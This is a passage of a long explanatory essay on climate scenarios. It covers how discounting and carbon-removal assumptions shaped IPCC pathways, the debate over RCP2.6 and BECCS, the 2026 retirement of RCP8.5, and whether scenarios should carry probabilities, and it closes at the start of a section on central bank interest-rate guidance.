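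The discount rate determines whether borrowing is worthwhile. Most of the models count a cost as smaller the later it falls. At a rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar spent next year counts as about 95 cents today, which is roughly what someone would have to invest now at 5 percent to have the dollar by then. A dollar spent in 50 years counts as only about 9 cents.

Suppose avoiding one more tonne of emissions today costs $100, and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $400. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later cost counts as 400/1.05⁵⁰, or about $35, today. The cheaper plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it later, even though removal costs four times as much.

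| Discount rate | What $400 in 50 years counts as today | Cheapest plan | Removal is cheaper if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $35 | emit now, remove later | $1,147 |
| 2% | $149 | avoid the tonne now | $269 |

The same calculation applies to every other cut. If unlimited removal will be available at $400 a tonne in 50 years, a model with a 5 percent discount rate makes only the cuts that cost less than $35 a tonne today and postpones the rest. At 2 percent, the threshold rises to $149. The calculation also treats the future $400 as certain and leaves out the chance that nobody will be able to remove the tonne, or be willing to pay for it.

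Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues found the same pattern in a full model with a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes (*The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, 2019). When they lowered the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent, the carbon price needed today rose from $21 to $55 a tonne. Overshoot fell from 46 to 16 percent of the budget, which reduced net removal over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. Net zero came later, in 2079 instead of 2072, because cutting emissions early leaves less overshoot to reverse and more time for the last and hardest cuts.

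Most detailed models use a discount rate of 5 or 6 percent, in line with market interest rates. Economists surveyed about the right rate for very long-term public decisions gave values of around 2 or 3 percent. Emmerling and colleagues favour the lower values, partly because a high rate shifts mitigation onto people who will already be living with most of the damage.

Modellers also have to choose a cost and a maximum speed of growth for an industry that hardly exists. BECCS does well in these calculations because it earns money from both selling energy and removing carbon, and the carbon price in a model can exceed $1,000 a tonne late in the century. McLaren and Markusson write in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* that BECCS was also easier to model than other kinds of removal.

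Cost explains carbon removal in 2°C pathways better than in 1.5°C pathways. Some models can produce 2°C pathways without any removal technology, but these cost more and require steeper early emissions cuts. For 1.5°C, the remaining carbon budget is so small that the models have no solution without removal, whatever the discount rate.

### How much removal the pathways contain

In the IPCC's 2014 assessment, 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with staying below 2°C had net negative emissions in the second half of the century, meaning the world removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) reported that bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) often removed as much as 1,000 billion tonnes by 2100 in such scenarios, roughly doubling the carbon budget. In the 2018 report, every pathway with little or no overshoot of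 1.5°C removed between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes over the century, though some avoided BECCS by using less energy and planting more forest.

The most recent set of scenarios comes from eight modelling teams who followed common instructions for the chapter by Gidden and colleagues. In their "Highest Ambition" scenarios, every country cuts emissions as fast as the teams think feasible.

| Billion tonnes removed a year | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
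|---|---|---|---|
| BECCS, 2014 assessment, below 2°C | | 2–10 | |
| BECCS, 2018 report, 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | 0–1 | 0–8 | 0–16 |
| All novel methods, 2026 Highest Ambition scenarios | 0–0.3 | 0.9–6.4 | 4.7–17.8 |

In 2016, two years after the IPCC's assessment, the world had one large demonstration plant for bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, estimate that people now remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Conventional methods, such as planting forests and managing soils, account for 99.9 percent of that. Novel methods, which include everything else, remove about 2 million tonnes, nearly all of it through BECCS and biochar (charcoal that farmers dig into soil).

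Novel removal has been growing by 40 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach 2 billion tonnes, the bottom of the 2014 range for 2050, in about 20 years. Solar power has grown almost as fast for 15 years, so this is conceivable. But solar panels produce electricity, which people already wanted to buy, whereas hardly anyone pays to bury carbon dioxide unless a government requires it or a company has made a climate promise. Companies have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned. Even if they finish everything now under construction, the total in 2030 will be about 8 million tonnes.

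### The case against the pathways

Beck and Mahony trace the story back to a September 2007 meeting where experts discussed the standard pathways that climate scientists would use in their next round of work. The choice for the lowest pathway was between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre, a measure of the extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and even its creators doubted that it was feasible. But Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would itself be a political choice, because scientists and politicians would then not consider that future.

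A committee checked the pathway's logic and calculations, and four replications by other modelling teams also reached 2.6. All of them depended on BECCS. The pathway became RCP2.6, the lowest of four pathways, of which RCP8.5 was the highest.

Beck and Mahony are bothered that these tests assessed technical soundness, whereas the IPCC's previous scenarios had to be socially plausible. They suspect that BECCS would have failed that earlier test. They argue that once the IPCC had approved RCP2.6, it seemed to show that the world could still meet the 2°C target, and it made BECCS, previously an exotic idea, seem necessary for ambitious targets. They call this a "world-making" power and say that RCP2.6 significantly influenced the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement.

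The history of the pathway is well documented, but its effect on the negotiations is mostly an inference, since Beck and Mahony name no government that changed its position because of RCP2.6. Some of the timing also suggests that the targets shaped the pathways. The European Union had endorsed a 2°C limit in 1996, and according to Beck and Mahony, European interest in the target was one reason the experts wanted such a low pathway. The 1.5°C goal also came before most of its pathways, because governments asked for the 2018 report when they adopted the Paris Agreement. RCP2.6 still plausibly helped maintain support for the 2°C target, since negotiators would have found it harder to defend a limit that the IPCC's models couldn't reach.

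McLaren and Markusson see BECCS as one in a series of promises. Since 1992, they write, the usual way of stating the climate goal has moved from stabilising greenhouse gases to percentage cuts in emissions, then atmospheric concentrations, carbon budgets and finally temperatures. The technologies promised alongside these goals were first nuclear power and energy efficiency, then carbon capture at coal and gas plants, then BECCS. Each began as a way to meet the target more cheaply, but as emissions kept rising, it became necessary for meeting the target at all. McLaren and Markusson call these "technologies of prevarication", though they accept that researchers often made the promises in good faith.

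In one example specific enough to check, they say the idea of making power stations "ready" for carbon capture made it easier to keep building fossil fuel plants. From 2009, Britain required large new plants to be capture-ready, and developers went on building gas plants without fitting the equipment. But British companies had been building gas plants since the early 1990s with no such promise, so the idea may have done more to make the plants look respectable than to get them built. The wider theory is harder to test, because if targets, models and promises all shape one another, almost any order of events will fit it.

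The best-known criticism is *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016). They pointed out that BECCS typically took up one to two times the area of India in the models, and that few policymakers knew this. They argued that easing off on cuts now would lead to only a small and temporary overshoot if the technology works. If it fails, the world will have given up its chance to stay below 2°C, and poor communities that emitted very little will suffer most. They called this an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". They thought governments should plan their cuts as if removal would never work at scale, though they didn't want to abandon it.

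This is good advice if the two mistakes are as unequal as they say. A country that cuts emissions too fast wastes some money, while a country that waits for a technology that never arrives can't undo the delay. There is less evidence for their further claim that the prospect of removal was already weakening policy. The University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction* says that the plans of many governments, including Britain's, were "unwittingly reliant" on removal, but it doesn't identify a decision that would otherwise have been different.

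### The modellers' reply

Modellers answer that they did what governments asked. After the IPCC's 2007 assessment, governments wanted to know how the world could stay below 2°C, and the teams added BECCS to all the major models because it made the target reachable. They also described the risks. *Betting on negative emissions*, a 2014 paper by fifteen scientists, including modellers, warned that widespread use of BECCS in scenarios could become a "dangerous distraction". The 2018 report said that the higher figures for BECCS in 2050 exceeded the maximum of 5 billion tonnes a year estimated in recent research.

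Van Vuuren, Hof and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Open discussion of negative emissions is urgently needed* that nearly all 2°C scenarios used removal, yet governments and companies were investing very little in it. They warned that unless governments soon made an explicit decision about removal, they would end up with no way to meet the Paris targets without it. In a letter to *Science* reposted by Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site opposed to climate engineering, critics of Anderson and Peters objected that calling removal a gamble would sideline a potentially important option.

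The reply is fair about what individual modellers said, but less convincing about what readers could have learned. The 2014 assessment spread its findings on removal over several chapters, so a minister who saw only an emissions line falling below zero in 2070 would have missed a warning in chapter 6. Beck and Mahony quote Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of the next assessment's work on physical science, as saying that the pathways had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way".

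Modellers have since changed some of the assumptions. For *Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot* (Riahi, Bertram and colleagues, 2021), nine teams applied the carbon budget only up to the year of net zero, so their pathways could not exceed the budget and remove the excess later. These pathways required more investment in the near term but made the world richer in the long run. Even without net negative emissions, they needed some carbon removal to balance what industry and farming still emitted. According to Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming*, the IPCC's 2022 assessment put pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C in a different category from those with a high overshoot. Readers could now see which pathways relied on removing a large excess of carbon later.

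For 1.5°C, that choice has largely disappeared. The 2018 report counted an overshoot as limited if it was below 0.1°C. In the 2026 Highest Ambition scenarios, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C because emissions did not fall as the earlier pathways required. Emissions cuts still make up most of the total effort up to net zero, and removal only about 16 percent. But if governments wait ten more years before raising their ambition, the peak is about 0.15°C higher, and the world has to remove about 28 percent more carbon between net zero and 2100. The pathways combined steep early cuts with later removal, so a government that counts on the removal but delays the cuts makes the pathway fail.

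### Policies and subsidies that cite the pathways

Governments have used figures from the pathways, and the clearest examples concern emissions cuts. The 2018 report found that 1.5°C pathways with little or no overshoot reduced carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Almost every government agreed to repeat those numbers in the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021. Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, had already drawn on the report's pathways in May 2019 when it recommended net zero by 2050. The following month, Britain replaced its legal target of an 80 percent cut with that goal.

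These documents are evidence against the idea that the pathways only weakened ambition. However, a net-zero target counts removal by definition, so the laws that required deeper emissions cuts also gave removal an official role. Politicians can adopt such a target without deciding how much removal it will rely on, and in 2026 only about a third of countries mentioned novel removal methods in their mid-century strategies.

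The preamble to the European Union's rules for certifying carbon removal, adopted in 2024, quotes the IPCC's finding that removal is "unavoidable" for reaching net zero. This is a documented link between the IPCC and EU policy, but one hardly needs a model to reach that finding, because any emissions that remain have to be balanced somehow. The rules also only certify removal, without paying for it.

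The connection between the pathways and subsidies is looser. In 2021 the US Congress provided $3.5 billion for four regional centres that would capture carbon dioxide directly from the air. Under the law, the country must deploy carbon removal on a large scale in the coming decades, as in the pathways, but the text has no reference to the IPCC. It also lists regional economic development, which can win votes for a project regardless of the climate models. In 2025 Sweden awarded the energy company Stockholm Exergi about 20 billion kronor for a BECCS plant. Swedish politicians had allowed for BECCS in the national climate target of 2017, a few years after the 2014 assessment. The timing is consistent with influence from the pathways, but Sweden also has many heating plants and paper mills that burn wood waste, so it was an obvious place to try the technology.

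Companies that hope to sell carbon removal follow the pathways closely. Drax, which burns wood pellets at a large British power station and wants to capture the carbon, summarised a report on them in *Evaluating global CDR uptake in modelled scenarios* (Johnson, 2024). Drax acknowledges there that some scenarios use 16 billion tonnes of BECCS a year in 2050, well above the 11.3 billion that the IPCC itself estimates is technically possible. That is surprisingly candid for a company with so much at stake. The summary is evidence that Drax reads about the pathways, but not that any British subsidy is based on them.

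Buyers have also cited the models. In 2022 the payments company Stripe, Google's parent Alphabet and three other companies promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal, pointing to projections that the world would need to remove billions of tonnes a year by 2050. This may be the best example of the pathways becoming slightly more accurate because people acted on them. But the market remains narrow. Microsoft alone accounts for 82 percent of purchases of novel removal, according to Edwards and colleagues.

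### Did removal weaken near-term cuts?

If governments had been relying on removal, one would expect them to have prepared for it, but mostly they didn't. In climatechange.ie's *Countries urged to start bargaining over negative emissions*, Peters said that climate negotiators knew removal was necessary but that he had never seen anyone take the matter further. He and Anderson had complained in 2016 that removal was almost completely absent from discussions of climate policy, and policymakers who hadn't heard of BECCS can't have postponed coal closures because of it.

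She could still be influenced indirectly. If the IPCC reports that 2°C is within reach, a finding that depends on the models including removal, she may conclude that a moderate policy is good enough. This version of the argument is more plausible and doesn't require anyone to have mentioned BECCS, but it is very hard to test because the influence would not appear in the records of her decision.

Slow emissions cuts have plenty of other explanations. Fossil fuels were cheap, their producers had political influence, and the benefits of one country's cuts go mostly to other countries. Emissions were also rising quickly before BECCS became common in the models. The pathways could still have slowed cuts further, but slow cuts are not evidence that they did.

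If the modellers had left carbon removal out, the 2014 assessment would have shown far fewer ways to stay below 2°C, all of them considerably more expensive, and the 2018 report would have had no 1.5°C pathways. Anderson and Peters would presumably hope that this honesty might have shocked governments into acting faster, but governments might equally have decided that the targets were hopeless and adopted weaker ones. The critics' case depends on the first response being more likely, and I know of no historical comparison that settles the question.

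### Experiments on public support

The philosopher Michel Bourban argues in *Overshoot and Recover* that pathways with large-scale carbon removal may discourage or delay emissions cuts. People may instead take climate change more seriously when they hear that scientists are considering such drastic measures. Researchers can test part of this argument by telling some people about carbon removal and comparing their support for emissions cuts with that of people who weren't told.

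In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues published an online experiment with 984 American adults. Some read about carbon removal in general, BECCS, or machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. These participants saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat were less supportive of policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. In some groups, the information also raised support in other ways, which partly offset the effect. Reading about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it increased conservatives' support for cutting emissions.

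In a much larger study of behaviour, published in 2024, Christine Merk and Gernot Wagner showed Facebook advertisements to about 340,000 people and measured whether they engaged with the work of a large American environmental group. Some advertisements mentioned carbon removal or solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. People engaged about as much after seeing these as after seeing ordinary climate messages, except when the wording was extreme.

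The results are easy to reconcile. Someone who has just read a page about BECCS may report slightly less worry in a survey immediately afterwards, while an advertisement she scrolls past is unlikely to change what she does. Together, the results suggest that just hearing about removal doesn't greatly reduce public support for emissions cuts. The critics, however, are mainly concerned about officials who work with the pathways for years and the industries that lobby those officials. A closer test of their claim would be to give civil servants two versions of the same 2°C pathway, one with removal and one without, and ask them to set an emissions target for 2035.

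## RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario retired in 2026

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways that climate scientists adopted after 2007. Its critics said it made the future look worse than anyone had reason to expect, the opposite of the complaint that critics of carbon removal made about the lowest pathway, RCP2.6. The number in each name is the extra heat in watts per square metre. In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for climate models called emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 implausible and left them out of their next set. Emissions have grown much more slowly than in RCP8.5. Either people heeded a warning, or the scenario was a poor guide from the start.

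### What the scenario assumed

RCP8.5, published in 2011, describes a world without climate policy. By 2100, the population reaches about 12 billion, carbon dioxide emissions triple, and coal use grows about fivefold. When oil runs short, factories turn coal into liquid fuel for vehicles. Solar, wind and nuclear power hardly get any cheaper, so coal keeps its advantage. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming under this scenario by the last two decades of the century. SSP5-8.5, a successor from 2017, reaches the same level of trapped heat through fast economic growth that runs on fossil fuels, with coal becoming the main source of energy for the world's cars.

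RCP8.5 looked less strange in 2011 than it does now. Emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. Even so, the developers meant RCP8.5 as a high case. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, put it at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines that modellers had published by 2011. Modellers don't write scenarios at random, so that ranking doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10 percent chance of coming true.

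### Why modellers wanted a strong signal

Temperature and rainfall vary from year to year in a climate model even if emissions stay the same. To see how greenhouse gases affect rainfall in Spain, for example, researchers have to run the model several times and average the results. The random variation in that average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. If the effect on rainfall is proportional to the trapped heat, a pathway that reaches 2.6 watts per square metre needs about eleven times as many runs as one that reaches 8.5 to show the effect equally clearly. Each run takes a lot of supercomputer time, so using a high-emissions scenario saves money.

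A high-emissions scenario can also be scientifically useful even if it is unlikely. A researcher who wants to study a world that is 3°C warmer can use the decades in which an RCP8.5 run passes 3°C. A high pathway also let scientists compare new models with old ones, because every earlier generation of scenarios had included a similar pathway.

Researchers developed the scenarios in an order that made it easy to overlook whether RCP8.5 was realistic. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021) explains that the IPCC first selected four levels of trapped heat so that climate modellers could start straight away. Other teams then worked out what kinds of society might produce them. The online guide to the pathways warned users not to attribute the differences between them to climate policy.

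### How a high case became "business as usual"

Many users did read them that way. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so anyone who wanted to know what would happen without it had only that pathway to look at. The IPCC had labelled a high scenario "business as usual" in its first report, in 1990, and Pielke and Ritchie say it gave RCP8.5 the same label. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes the mistake partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

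Labeling SSP5-8.5 a no-policy baseline affects any study that measures the benefits of policy. The scenario leads to about 4.7°C of warming in 2100, so a policy that holds warming to 2°C appears to prevent 2.7°C. Against a more typical no-policy baseline of 3.5°C, the same policy prevents 1.5°C. Newspapers then reported the larger damages under SSP5-8.5 as what the world was heading for.

Pielke and Ritchie found almost 7,200 papers on Google Scholar from the start of 2020 to mid-2021 that used RCP8.5. The count shows how widely the scenario was used, but not how many papers treated it as the expected future. In *Emissions* (*Nature*, 2020), Hausfather and Peters told their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

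The US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment also used RCP8.5, as its "higher" scenario, with RCP4.5 as its "lower" one. France's financial supervisor, the ACPR, used RCP8.5 for weather damage in its 2020 pilot climate exercise for banks and insurers. That was a reasonable choice for a stress test, which is meant to check whether a bank could survive a bad case. The choice also made less difference than it would have in a longer exercise, because this one ended in 2050. In the IPCC's 2013 figures, RCP8.5 is only about 0.6°C warmer than RCP4.5 in the middle of the century, compared with 1.9°C at the end.

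Pielke and Ritchie also say that consultancies and start-ups were building RCP8.5 into the climate-risk products they sold to governments and companies. Their example of the US government's social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, is weaker. They write that the government derived this figure from IPCC scenarios. The official estimates at the time instead used emissions projections from a Stanford University modelling exercise, which had high baselines of its own but did not use RCP8.5.

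### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The IPCC had once tried to prevent this kind of misreading. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, contained 40 scenarios and deliberately did not call any of them the most likely or attach probabilities. The IPCC built the set around four stories, an even number, so that nobody could take the middle one as a best guess.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that governments have to know how likely warming is before they can decide how to respond. If the experts wouldn't give probabilities, he argued, policy analysts, who knew less, would have to estimate their own. Two months later, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the possible outcomes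 and not guess which was most likely. Emissions depend on what societies choose, and the two researchers thought expert probabilities would hide how little was known. Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to put probabilities on things nobody can measure.

His prediction about readers came true almost at once. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper (2001) estimated a probability range for warming by treating 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, since the IPCC had given no likelihoods. Their 90 percent range for warming between 1990 and 2100 without climate policy was 1.7 to 4.9°C. This range depended on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC's teams happened to write, although equal weights sound neutral. Ten more variants of a coal-heavy future would have raised it without any new evidence about coal.

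Some people cared about the missing probabilities because of how they affected readers. According to a 2012 review quoted by Pielke and Ritchie, environmental groups criticised the 2000 scenarios for suggesting that emissions might fall somewhat without climate policy. The groups evidently feared that governments would relax.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposed starting from the decision. Suppose a city can add a metre to its sea wall for $100 million, which would prevent $1 billion of damage if warming is severe and none otherwise. The extra metre is worth building if the chance of severe warming is above 10 percent. The council only needs to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold, not on an exact probability. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because a council that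 has no idea whether the chance is 2 percent or 20 percent still can't decide.

Probabilities for emissions also have Morgenstern's problem, because people may react to them. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) calls this "human reflexive uncertainty". Conditional probabilities avoid part of the problem. An estimate of emissions without climate policy does not become false when governments adopt such a policy, although investors may still react to the estimate.

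The 2008 paper estimated that, without climate policy, energy use could emit between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon over the century, or about 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions in SSP5-8.5 total roughly 8,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the same hundred years, including what the world had already emitted by 2023. So three years before RCP8.5 came out, a reader could have learned that emissions this high were near the top of the estimated range even without climate policy.

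Researchers still disagree about whether to use probabilities to assess climate risk. Venmans and Carr (2022) argue that long-term investors and insurers need a single probability distribution for future temperatures. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, a reply to Hausfather and Peters, Lawrence and two co-authors (2020) rejected probabilities as a foundation for assessing climate risk.

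### The 2026 replacements

On 7 April 2026, ScenarioMIP, the international group that designs shared scenarios for climate modellers, published its new set in *Geoscientific Model Development*. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They attribute this to the falling cost of renewables, the arrival of climate policy and recent trends in emissions, but don't say how much each contributed.

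The new set has seven scenarios. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimated their warming with a simple climate model when the emissions data came out in September. The ranges in brackets reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds, which would remain even if we knew future emissions exactly.

| Scenario | Emissions | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | as high as plausible, after governments undo climate policies | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
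| High-to-Low | like High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | like Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | warming likely to stay below 2°C | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | large overshoot of 1.5°C, then heavy carbon removal | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | as little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

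Carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100 are half as high in the High scenario as in SSP5-8.5. The High scenario is still dangerous, with about a 60 percent chance that warming passes 4°C by 2150. The bottom of the range has moved up, and even in the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C.

The group again declined to give probabilities, saying that researchers don't agree on the judgements these would need. But it still makes vague statements about probability. It defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring, and it expects people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios between them. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario, but many readers will treat it as one because of its name and because it is based on current policies.

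None of the seven new scenarios describes a world without climate policy. This removes the scenario that people misread as business as usual, but it also means nobody can use the new set to measure what climate policy has achieved so far.

### President Trump's response

On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own RCP8.5 projections were wrong. Several newspapers and websites repeated the claim, and some added that the IPCC had created the scenario.

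McSweeney and colleagues corrected the post at Carbon Brief three days later. The IPCC no longer writes scenarios or decides when to drop them, so it had not admitted anything. ScenarioMIP had treated the IPCC's comments like anyone else's. The IPCC also said in a statement that it did not own the scenarios. RCP8.5 was never a forecast, so lower emissions can't prove it wrong.

These corrections are accurate about who wrote the April paper, but they leave out some of the history. If Pielke and Ritchie are right, the IPCC chose the four pathways and then told readers that RCP8.5 was business as usual. It is understandable if people who had heard for years that the world was heading for RCP8.5 thought somebody had forecast it.

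Trump's administration had made a more careful criticism in an executive order of May 2025, calling it misleading to present RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters had said much the same in 2020. The order directed agencies to rely on highly unlikely scenarios only where the law required it or the scenario was otherwise relevant. It is one of the clearest effects RCP8.5 has had on government, and it works against climate policy. Overstating a warning can defeat its purpose by giving opponents a good argument.

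### Did the warning prevent the outcome?

RCP8.5 would count as self-defeating if its publication had led people to emit less. But climate policy could have lowered emissions without RCP8.5, renewables could have become cheap for reasons unrelated to the warnings, or emissions might never have risen that far anyway.

Hausfather and colleagues think most of the apparent improvement was not real. Warming in a preliminary version of Medium is about 1.7°C lower than in RCP8.5, but the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's 2022 database average about 3.5°C, only 0.7°C above Medium. They attribute that 0.7°C to progress in policy and technology, and the other 1.0°C to RCP8.5 having been a high case to begin with. They admit that nobody can know how much warming there would have been without that progress, but other estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement are close to theirs. The International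 Energy Agency expected 3.5°C, and Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows governments' climate policies, expected 3.6°C.

Pielke thinks RCP8.5 was implausible from the start, so he doesn't credit climate policy with making it implausible. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he tells a story about his son, who grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16. At that rate he would have been nine feet tall at 28. A doctor recommended a good diet and plenty of rest, and the boy stopped growing at six feet two, but not because of the advice.

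He objects that, by his count, energy from coal grows about eightfold in RCP8.5 and the scenario needs five times the world's proven coal reserves. It also requires the rapid fall in the cost of solar power to end, although costs had been falling for fifty years. Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had made the coal argument in 2017, calling such an expansion "exceptionally unlikely".

The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Pielke accuses climate scientists of claiming that policy moved the world from about 4.8°C to 2.7°C, but Hausfather and colleagues claim only a third of that drop, about 0.7°C. They concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but insist that a doubling was. The two camps still disagree about the 3.5°C baseline. Pielke and Ritchie believe that every scenario in the set, including the lower ones, relies on too much coal, which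 would make the real progress smaller than 0.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues argue that the average baseline may instead be too low for the world of 2011, because modellers wrote many of the baselines in the database after that year, when clean energy was already getting cheaper.

RCP8.5 probably looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* reports that around 2010 many researchers expected existing policies to lead to about 4°C of warming. It also quotes a 2008 paper in which Pielke himself and two colleagues criticised baselines for assuming that economies would cut their carbon use without being made to, which they called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst".

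Coal gives the best evidence about causes. Rapid growth in world coal use ended around 2013, two years after RCP8.5 was published and two years before the Paris Agreement. In China, which burns about half the world's coal, heavy industry was slowing and the government had begun a campaign against smog. In the United States, cheap shale gas was replacing coal in power stations. Neither change depended on a climate scenario. Fuel made from coal is an even clearer case, because RCP8.5 assumed its use would grow rapidly and it never did, though hardly any government had to pass a climate law to stop it. Pielke also cites a 2021 study he co-wrote, which found that slower growth in income per person explained much of the gap between the baselines and actual emissions.

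Solar power is harder to attribute to one cause. Venmans and Carr note that renewables now outcompete coal in some countries without policy support, which seems to suggest that technology was the cause. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments paid for much of the fall in cost. American public research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment all helped. Some of that money had little to do with the climate, since the American programme was a response to an oil crisis and China wanted an export industry. Germany's subsidies were partly a response to climate warnings, but those warnings came in the 1990s, so RCP8.5, which dates from 2011, can't have prompted the subsidies.

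The warnings of climate science as a whole have therefore probably been somewhat self-defeating, in the welcome sense that they helped make clean energy cheap. The case that RCP8.5 itself had this effect is weak. Governments had plenty of other warnings, and none of these accounts gives an example of a coal plant or law that would have turned out differently without RCP8.5. The gap between the scenario and the present trajectory exists mostly because the scenario's projected emissions were so high to begin with.

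### Telling a successful warning from a wrong forecast

After a successful warning, as after a mistaken one, the predicted disaster does not happen. Suppose a scientist warns of 4.7°C of warming and the world is now on course for 2.9°C. She did a great service if the world would have reached 4.7°C without her warning, but she was wrong if it would have reached 2.9°C anyway. Temperature measurements cannot distinguish these cases, and the scientist and her critics each have a strong motive to believe the one that favors them.

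Checking early whether emissions follow the scenario doesn't help much either. According to TABLE's summary, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020 because it matched total emissions since 2005 better than the other three pathways did. But the pathways differ little in their first years, and running totals are slow to show a change of direction. Annual emissions had already levelled off, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

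In December 2019 the energy analyst Michael Liebreich forecast that within ten years people would no longer consider RCP8.5 plausible, as he recalls in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*. He was right, but his forecast would have come true whether policy, cheap solar or a bad assumption about coal was responsible, so its success doesn't show why the scenario failed. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's 2017 paper is more useful because it identified the assumption that would fail.

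The most helpful record would have been a probability, written down in 2011, that emissions would get as high as RCP8.5 without any climate policy. If that probability had been 5 percent, nobody could have called the scenario business as usual or could now credit policy with the whole difference between the scenario and actual emissions. A list of the scenario's main assumptions, with a figure for each in 2020 and 2030, would have helped almost as much. Coal-to-liquid plants, the price of solar panels and income per person can all be checked in countries with hardly any climate policy. The scenario was wrong if its assumptions fail even in those countries, but the policies probably worked if the assumptions fail only where governments acted.

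Researchers have a chance to do better with the Medium scenario, which freezes policy as it stood in 2025. In 2040 they could rerun the same model with the policies governments actually adopted. If the new run matched actual emissions, policy would explain why they differed from Medium. If a large gap remained, the model must have been wrong about something else, such as the price of batteries. Somebody would have to keep the 2025 model and its inputs in working order until then. To find out whether the scenario had prompted the policies, historians would also need governments' records of why they adopted them.

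## Central bank guidance on interest rates

When a central bank says where its interest rate is likely to go, it usually wants people to act on the statement, whereas climate modellers did not publish RCP8.5 to bring about the future it described. The bank also sets the rate it is forecasting, so it can make its forecast come true, which no energy agency or climate modeller can do. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that anyone reacted to it. It matters more whether lenders and borrowers behaved differently because of the forecast, and what happened to them if the bank changed its mind.

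### Why a central bank wants people to react

A central bank directly controls only a very short-term rate, roughly what banks pay to borrow overnight. Mortgages and company loans last for years, and their cost depends on where lenders expect the short rate to be over that time. Suppose the one-year rate is 4 percent and lenders expect it to be 4 percent next year too. A two-year loan will then cost about 4 percent a year. If the central bank persuades lenders that next year's rate will be 3 percent, the two-year rate falls to about 3.5 percent straight away, before the bank has decided anything. (Lenders also want some extra return for tying up their money, which this example leaves out.)

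If investors expect a central bank to fight inflation, long-term interest rates rise as soon as inflation threatens, and the bank may hardly have to move its own rate. This works only while investors believe that the bank would raise its rate if it had to. In a 2005 lecture, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, compared the effect to Diego Maradona's second goal against England at the 1986 World Cup. Maradona ran past five players in almost a straight line because the defenders kept expecting him to swerve.

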